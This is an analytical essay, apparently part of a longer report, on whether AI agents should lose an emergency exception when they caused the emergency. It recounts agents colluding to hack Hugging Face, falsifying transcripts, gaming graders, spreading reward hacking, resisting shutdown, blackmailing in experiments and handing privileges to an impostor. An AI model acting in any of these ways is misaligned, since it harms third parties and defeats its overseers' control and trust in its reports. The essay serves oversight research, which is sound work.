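An agent's part in an emergency can also be hard to see because many others contributed. Suppose 34 agents share a 1,000 GB disk that holds 805 GB of the firm's own data. Thirty of the agents are instances (separate running copies) of one model, and each has written 5 GB of debug files. The other four run on a different model, and each has written 10 GB of reports. Five engineers have each kept 10 GB of old test data because one of the thirty instances advised them to. The total is 1,045 GB, and the instance that gave the advice now plans to delete the backups.

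No single agent or engineer passes the but-for test, because removing any one contribution frees at most 10 GB and the disk is 45 GB short. The test gives a different result when the enforcer removes several contributions together.

| Whose contributions the enforcer removes | Data that remains | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The instance that wants the exception | 1,040 GB | No |
| That instance and the engineers it advised | 990 GB | Yes |
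| All 30 instances of its model | 895 GB | Yes |
| All 34 agents | 855 GB | Yes |

### Whose acts count

If only the acts of the instance invoking the exception count, no instance is held responsible for what another did. But thirty instances could then fill a disk together, and each could still invoke the exception.

Counting the contributions of every instance of the model together closes that gap. Instances of one model tend to behave alike, so they may fill a disk together without ever communicating. But an instance that wrote no debug files, and perhaps asked for a bigger disk, would also lose the exception. The rule would also have to cover only the operator's own instances, or a firm could lose the exception because of what someone else's agent did.

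An operator could go further and treat all of its agents as a single actor, much as the Enron tribunal held Argentina responsible as a whole. This gives the operator a strong reason to supervise them. In a large firm, though, some agent will have contributed to almost any failure, so hardly any agent could use the exception.

Counting the people and agents that an instance influenced is the only option that includes the bad advice without also including the other 29 instances. It requires the most evidence, because the enforcer has to know why the engineers kept their data. If the agent truthfully told them that the disk was filling up and they kept the data anyway, that was their decision. If it told them there was plenty of room when it knew otherwise, the enforcer could fairly attribute their 50 GB to the agent.

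The narrowest rule works well enough if each agent pursues only its own task, but badly if agents make sacrifices for one another, as some did in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The incident shows how much investigators can learn about harm that many agents caused together, although it didn't involve an emergency exception.

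OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method, so they looked for a way to trick the program that would grade them. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A bar on invoking a self-caused emergency would hardly deter such agents if it covered only the invoking instance's own acts. One agent could fill a disk and accept the consequences, and another whose log showed no part in this could then cite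 the full disk as an emergency and delete the backups.

The wider rules would have covered many innocent instances. The 700 attackers were well under a tenth of the agents that OpenAI launched. Even on the message board, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. That agent had apparently also found the credentials used in the attack, so even a single instance's record can be mixed.

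Staying out of the attack may not be enough to clear an agent of responsibility. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. If the operator had required its agents to report attacks, the agent that stayed out would have breached that duty by not reporting this one.

### Six days on site

The investigators visited OpenAI three times, for six days in all. They worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. They connected the two by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

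They also tested whether they had enough transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and searching for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93. For another six, they found the likely author or the author of the script that sent the message.

The investigators based their first conclusions on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators received the fuller set for their third visit, and only then learned that agents had falsified some of their own records. Even that set was missing small parts of most transcripts and covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

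The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two agents' discoveries.

### Who started it

Wijk and colleagues could identify the agent that founded the main message board on 8 July, when it asked for help with an impossible task. They could also follow the main steps of the attack. The founding agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anybody had credentials. On 10 July a second agent found some on the internet, and the next day it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A third agent then ran its own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents active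 on the board at the time quickly joined in.

The records show who posted first and who read those posts, but not what the readers would have done without them, so they don't settle whether the founding agent caused the attack. Other agents had already been using a different board for about five hours without the founder knowing. If the founder had never posted, they might have gathered there and attacked Hugging Face anyway. Agents also seem to have invented some things independently, such as personal mailboxes.

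A replay might have helped, but the investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The agents' reasons are also only partly clear. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the grading program or information about it, and 25 were following another agent's assignment or an agreed division of work. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. They couldn't explain why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July.

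People contributed as well. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, which gave agents a reason to look for other ways in. OpenAI had paused some tests after an earlier security breach and approved their restart on 7 July. The report's agreed questions didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so the report can help divide responsibility among the agents, but not between the agents and OpenAI.

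### False entries and a compromised reader

Agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they mistakenly believed the grading program would read them. About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained false entries about what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out having missed more careful falsification.

A tamper-evident log wouldn't have solved this, because it would also preserve entries that were false when written. An enforcer could compare an agent's log with those of other agents and the machines it used, though cooperating agents might falsify their logs too. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record and display AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

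Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

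The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another instance review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

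GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but aren't confident they would have noticed any. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that there was no way to confirm that the model hadn't deceived them. If an operator counts all instances of a model as contributors, it can hardly let another instance of that model decide who contributed. A model from a different developer would have less reason to protect the agents, though it could still make ordinary mistakes.

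### Investigating with the company's permission

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed to seven questions, which left out the agents' earlier message boards and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

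The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. They say they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time giving them a much fuller set of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had made clear this would not be a full root-cause investigation.

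METR had already described what a fuller investigation would need, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would keep a systematic record of such incidents, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also test what happens when developers leave certain data out of training. This work could take weeks or months.

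Two of these powers matter especially for the bar. Running the models would let investigators test whether the attack needed a particular agent. Evidence from training could show whether every instance shares the tendency that led to the harm. A shared tendency is the best argument for counting the instances together.

### Measuring one agent's influence on another

In the Hugging Face incident, nobody controlled which agents saw the message board. The agents that found it were often already looking for a way to cheat, so comparing them with the rest would exaggerate the board's influence. An experimenter can avoid this by deciding what each agent sees.

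*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could report the fault instead. In most experiments, agents could also see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

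In one experiment with live teams, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. These figures probably exaggerate the teammate's influence, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may well have tempted its teammates too. Vaid removed this bias in a later experiment by planting the teammates' submissions. The last column of the table gives the probability, estimated from the later results with the excess-risk formula, that an agent that cheated after seeing one accepted cheat would otherwise have stayed honest.

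| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | Cheated after seeing one | Probability that seeing it was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 0.71 |

Assuming that seeing a cheat never makes an agent more honest, nearly half of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated after seeing a cheat would have cheated anyway. An enforcer who blamed the first cheater for all of these cases would often be wrong, even though the first cheater's influence was large.

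By contrast, all 84 instances of Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test after seeing an accepted cheat. If an operator ran both models and counted all its agents together, those 84 would lose the exception because of conduct they had refused to copy.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted honest agents too, and by the last round on the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. Silence can therefore be a measurable contribution, and an operator could reasonably require its agents to warn one another. Once the check had accepted a cheat, warnings worked much less well,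 and 82% of agents still cheated.

The influence mostly stayed with the instance that had seen the cheat. On a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work visible, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new instance took over with only the first instance's notes, 39% cheated if the first had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. This gives some support for judging instances separately when they share little more than notes.

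All these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages don't carry over to disks or backups. An operator could run a similar experiment on its own agents, for example by showing some of them a teammate that postpones a disk expansion and then uses the exception.

### The flash crash

People still disagree about who caused the crash of 6 May 2010, even though financial markets keep much better records than most operators do. American share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

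Market regulators the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises their conclusion that one large investor triggered the crash. The investor was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. A program sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

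That rule made the program's effect depend on what other traders did. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began quickly passing contracts among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the investor's order made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. As with the debug files in the server case, the order looks large or small depending on what it is compared with.

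The 2010 report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London. In April 2015 American authorities charged Sarao with spoofing, placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. They alleged that Sarao's large sell orders on the day of the crash helped create an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence required proof of how much the orders had contributed to the crash.

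Sceptics point out that Sarao used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and switched the program off a few minutes before prices hit bottom. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied detailed market data and concluded that the spoofing did not cause the crash. It could still have done so, since an order can frighten other traders into selling even if its owner later cancels it.

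The exchange's records could show who placed each order, its size, and when the trader changed or cancelled it. This was enough to support a spoofing case, but not to establish what thousands of other traders would have done without Sarao's orders. His orders were already in the records when the regulators wrote their report, but the records didn't draw anyone's attention to him.

The prosecutors could succeed without settling the argument because spoofing is illegal whether or not a crash follows. An operator could treat unapproved message boards like muted warnings, forbidding them and withdrawing the exception from any agent that uses one. It wouldn't have to work out how much that agent added to what 700 others did.

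## Deciding while the emergency is under way

Even a simple ban, such as one on unapproved message boards, takes time to enforce if nobody yet knows who broke it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The server agent has much less time, because the database will stop in 12 minutes.

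Hugging Face could protect itself first and look for the culprit afterwards, but the bar requires finding the culprit first. An enforcer with minutes to decide needs either a quick test or a rule that avoids the full inquiry.

### How often a quick test refuses the wrong agent

Suppose agents invoke the exception 1,000 times, and they caused 50 of those emergencies themselves. A quick test catches 80% of the 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, so it flags 40 self-created emergencies and 95 others. If the operator refuses the exception in every flagged case, about 70% of the refusals (95 of 135) block action in an emergency that the agent did not cause.

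The test does so badly because innocent cases outnumber self-created ones by 19 to 1. The table shows how the result changes with the number of self-created cases.

| Self-created cases per 1,000 | Self-created cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |

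Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more self-created emergencies. With 50 self-created cases, if a test caught all of them but also flagged 10% of the other cases, 66% of the refusals it led to would be wrong. If it caught 80% and flagged only 1% of the other cases, 19% would be wrong.

With the same figures, if the operator wants to refuse only when the agent more likely than not created the emergency, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely to appear in an emergency the agent created as in one it did not create. For this test the ratio is only 8 (80% divided by 10%). Two such tests together would reach 64 if their errors were independent, but tests that use the same log will often make the same mistake. To be 90% sure, the operator would need a ratio of 171.

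Operators don't know the true share of self-created cases. They could estimate it by fully investigating a random sample of invocations, including some that the test passed, but the share may change. If refusals deter agents and self-created cases fall from 50 to 10, while the 950 innocent ones continue, the test flags 8 self-created cases and still flags 95 innocent ones. About 92% of refusals are then wrong, so the bar looks worse by this measure even though it has deterred most self-created cases.

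An operator can do some of the work before an emergency, for example by having a program keep a daily tally of the space each agent's changes take up and the duties each agent has missed. On day 21 the enforcer could then look up the 120 GB of debug files and the postponed expansion within seconds. The enforcer would still have to judge whether the agent had good reasons for either.

### Presuming that the agent is responsible

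A presumption is quicker to apply than a test of what caused the emergency. The agent loses the exception if it changed the failing system within a set period before the emergency, unless it can show that it didn't cause the emergency. The enforcer only has to search the log for the agent's changes.

In the server case, a seven-day window covers only the muting of the warning, which took up no space. An agent that knows the length of the window can also make its changes early and wait for it to pass. A longer window would cover many innocent cases, because an agent that looks after a server every day has acted on it in almost any period. If the presumption applied to all 50 self-created cases and 90% of the innocent ones, 855 of the 905 resulting refusals (94%) would be wrong.

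The operator could narrow the presumption to changes that affect whatever ran out. For a full disk, that means changes that added data, held back capacity or silenced a capacity alarm. The presumption could also cover any change still in effect, however old. It would then cover the debug setting from day 1 on day 21, because nobody had reversed it.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the agent, as the Vermont court did with Squires. Squires had until his trial to find evidence, but an agent has only minutes. An innocent server agent could point to the engineer's request for debug files and its own forecast from day 9, if the enforcer can find both in records the agent can't edit. Operators could make this easier by having agents record their reasons whenever they change a setting. A careless agent would often have nothing useful to show. A scheming agent would record a plausible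 reason, so this defence is better at separating careful agents from careless ones than at detecting scheming.

A broad presumption also gives agents a reason to avoid useful work. An agent would lose the exception by compressing old records, because that touches the disk, but could keep it by neglecting the disk or by asking another agent to make a risky change. To prevent this, the operator would have to count missed duties and delegated changes as contact with the system.

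### The 30-second rule for automated cars

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses a look-back window in its crash reporting rules. It requires companies it has named to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts.

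NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the time it takes to pass control between driver and car, and for mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands what the automation is doing. NHTSA adds that a different window could make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The original order also used 30 seconds, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021).

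Because of the window, a system that hands control back one second before impact still counts as engaged. An operator would likewise want to count an agent as engaged if it ends its session just before the disk fills.

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For systems that can do all the driving, companies must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and they report many less serious crashes monthly.

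The previous version of the order required companies to report some of the worst crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. In May 2026 NHTSA kept the amended order unchanged, and it plans to turn it into a regulation.

None of this establishes what caused a crash. A vehicle counts as "involved" even if it touched nothing, as long as somebody alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to file reports whether or not they have verified the facts or agree with them. NHTSA then decides which crashes to investigate, and may inspect vehicles and crash sites, demand more information and look for safety defects. For three-quarters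 of the reports, it expects the first review to take about 15 minutes each, which is longer than the 12 minutes the server agent has.

The window works because a false alarm does little harm. NHTSA estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare a report. Under the bar, however, a false alarm could cause a firm to lose its database. An operator could therefore use a similar window to decide which emergencies to investigate, but should be much more cautious about using it to refuse the exception. The window would also need to be longer than the thirty seconds that suits a change of control in a car, because a changed server setting can do harm for weeks.

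A window also depends on records that cover it. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring vehicle recorders to capture more data from before a crash (*Event Data Recorders*, 2025). NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may still report more crashes than one that relies on customer reports, because it hears about more of them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the amended order for doing too little about underreporting. A presumption that relies on logged contact would have the same bias, since the agents with the best logs would lose the exception most often.

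### Refusing when the log has gaps

A completeness rule works against that bias by withholding the exception when part of the log is missing. If the recorder numbers its entries and links them in a hash chain, a program can check three weeks of entries very quickly without interpreting them.

The rule is aimed at agents that destroy evidence. Perez describes a case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. An agent with something to hide benefits from deleting an entry if the operator treats gaps leniently, but has no reason to delete it if the gap would count against the agent as much as the entry.

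The drawback is that emergencies often damage logs. A full disk, a power cut or an intruder can stop the recorder. If logs have gaps in one in five emergencies that the agent didn't cause, the rule refuses 190 of the 950 innocent agents, twice as many as the quick test. An attacker could also delete a few entries to stop an agent from repairing the damage.

The enforcer can avoid most of these refusals by counting a gap in the logs against an agent only when the agent could have caused it. Applying this limit takes minutes if the operator has put the recorder on a machine that the agent can't reach, because someone else almost certainly caused any gap there. But all three versions of the server agent could have perfect logs, so the rule ensures that reviewers will have evidence later without showing who caused the emergency.

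### The people who pay for a refusal

The main objection to refusing is that the victims of a real emergency suffer for the agent's fault, even when the enforcer is right about the agent.

A rough calculation shows how much a refusal has to achieve. Let L be the net loss from refusing an act that would have done more good than harm, and let D be the value of the future harm that a correct refusal deters. All 135 refusals in the illustration cost L, but only 40 of them bring D. Refusing is worthwhile only if

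40D > 135L, or D > 3.4L

Each correct refusal must therefore prevent future losses more than three times as large as the loss it causes now.

Supporters of the bar can reply that future victims matter as much as present ones. However, refusals protect future victims mainly from agents that plan ahead.

Another reply is that the agent may be unreliable. An agent that misjudged the disk space may also misjudge whether deleting the backups is necessary, and a scheming agent may lie about it. Refusing can then protect the victims. This seems the better argument, since it doesn't depend on deterring the agent or on what the agent deserves. But it supports having somebody else check the deletion, not letting the database fail.

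Supporters could also point out that when one agent is refused permission to act, someone else may still be able to, but this is true only if the operator has arranged an alternative in advance. Without one, the objection is decisive in most cases. It is weaker against rules that allow the rescue but change who decides or what the agent may do.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A handover rule gives the decision to a person or separate system that took no part in the events. Whoever decides can judge whether the deletion is necessary given the current facts, without working out who filled the disk.

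Handover can also reduce the damage from a poor test. Suppose the operator hands over only the 135 flagged cases, and an engineer answers in time in 70% of them. About 40 cases then go unanswered, and fewer than 30 of those are innocent. Refusing outright would have blocked action in 95 innocent cases.

But the exception exists because people are sometimes slow or unavailable, and even those who are present may not act. Perez describes how an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Pressing that button requires no expertise or permission, whereas an engineer woken at night has to understand a database before acting.

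Perez also summarises research finding that people who supervise machines tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong, and lose concentration when they rarely have to act. Some legal scholars call such a supervisor a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame without real control. An engineer who expects to take the blame has a reason to refuse whenever the facts are unclear.

A separate AI system can answer in seconds. It should preferably come from a different developer, and given the results of ReplayRCA, the operator should test it on live decisions.

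The operator must also control to whom the agent can hand over the decision. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could exploit a careless handover rule by declaring an emergency and offering to take charge.

Handing the decision to an engineer removes only part of an agent's reward for creating an emergency. An agent that wants the backups gone may still succeed if the engineer sees no other way to save the database. The agent can also call the engineer too late to look for another way. An operator could guard against this by requiring agents to call early, for example when less than a day of free space remains at the current rate of growth.

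### Allowing only reversible steps

Under a containment rule, the agent may take only protective steps that somebody can undo later. In the server case, it could pause the import, turn off the debug files or make the database read-only, but it could not delete the backups.

This could be enough. Suppose the import is writing 1 GB a minute and 12 GB is free, so the disk will fill in 12 minutes. If the agent pauses the import, ordinary growth and the debug files together add about 10.7 GB a day, and the disk lasts about 27 hours. If the agent also turns off the debug files, only the ordinary growth of 5 GB a day remains, and the disk lasts nearly two and a half days. By then an engineer could add space or decide what to delete. The customer has to wait for the import, but nobody loses any data.

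The agent can take these steps without proving its innocence, and it can no longer gain permission to delete anything by creating an emergency. The operator still has to choose the steps carefully, because a scheming agent might want to take some reversible steps, such as pausing the recorder or an alarm.

Stopping something can also cause harm. Perez points out that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to stop the equipment in a set order. Pausing a payment may make it miss a deadline, which can't be undone.

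Instructions alone are a weak way to enforce such limits. Perez cites experiments in which models were more likely to resist a shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The operator should therefore give the agent an emergency credential that can pause the import but can't delete backups.

The operator also needs rules for what happens next. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A containment rule should at least require the system to save the log and a snapshot of the server, and should name the person who can restart the import.

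Containment doesn't help when every useful step is permanent, such as burning a field to make a firebreak. For these emergencies the operator needs an additional rule, probably handing over the decision if someone can answer in time.

### Acting now and reviewing later

Under a review rule, the agent is allowed to act and its earlier conduct is examined afterwards, in line with Robinson's proposal for people who cause their own emergencies. This saves the live data, but it also allows an agent that created the emergency as a pretext for deleting the backups to delete them.

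The evidence still needs to be preserved from the start. NHTSA kept its five-day deadline for crash reports partly because valuable information might disappear without an early report. If an operator suspends log deletion as soon as an agent invokes the exception, reviewers can have more time to reach a conclusion.

The rule deters agents more when reviewers examine a larger share of invocations. If they examine one in five and recognise 80% of the self-created emergencies among them, only 16% of self-created emergencies have any consequence. The penalty must then be more than 6.25 times the agent's gain for the expected penalty to exceed that gain. If reviewers examine every invocation, the penalty only has to exceed 1.25 times the gain. Reviewing every case should be feasible if agents use the exception rarely, and frequent use would itself be a reason to investigate.

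### Whether a later sanction deters the agent or its operator

That calculation assumes that the agent cares about the penalty. A person who expects to go to prison has a reason to behave now, but an instance of an agent may finish its task and stop before the review begins. If the operator then withdraws the exception from later instances, the instance that filled the disk loses nothing unless it cares what happens to them. The threat is more likely to influence an agent that knows the rule, has a long task, and expects to need the exception again.

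Retraining can change how later versions of a model behave even if the prospect of it did not deter the earlier version. But because training relies on what reviewers find, it may teach the model to avoid creating emergencies or only to avoid leaving evidence of them.

Severe threats may also backfire. Perez describes an Anthropic experiment in which several leading models were threatened with decommissioning in a simulated company and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Perez cautions that such scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that the results show what is possible rather than what is common. Still, if an operator announces that it will shut down any agent found to have caused an emergency, agents have a reason to hide their part in it.

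The operator is a more dependable target for penalties. It expects to be in business next year, and it can respond by adding disk space, supervising its agents more closely or keeping an engineer on call. NHTSA's order similarly applies to companies. A company that fails to report properly risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The penalty is for breaking the reporting rules, so NHTSA doesn't have to prove what caused the crash.

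An operator that reviews its own agents has a reason to blame the customer's import, especially if a finding against the agent would cost the operator money. It also has a reason to keep poor records unless missing records are penalized. If the penalties are very high, the operator can avoid them by giving no agent the exception, which leaves nobody to act when a disk fills at night and the engineer doesn't answer.
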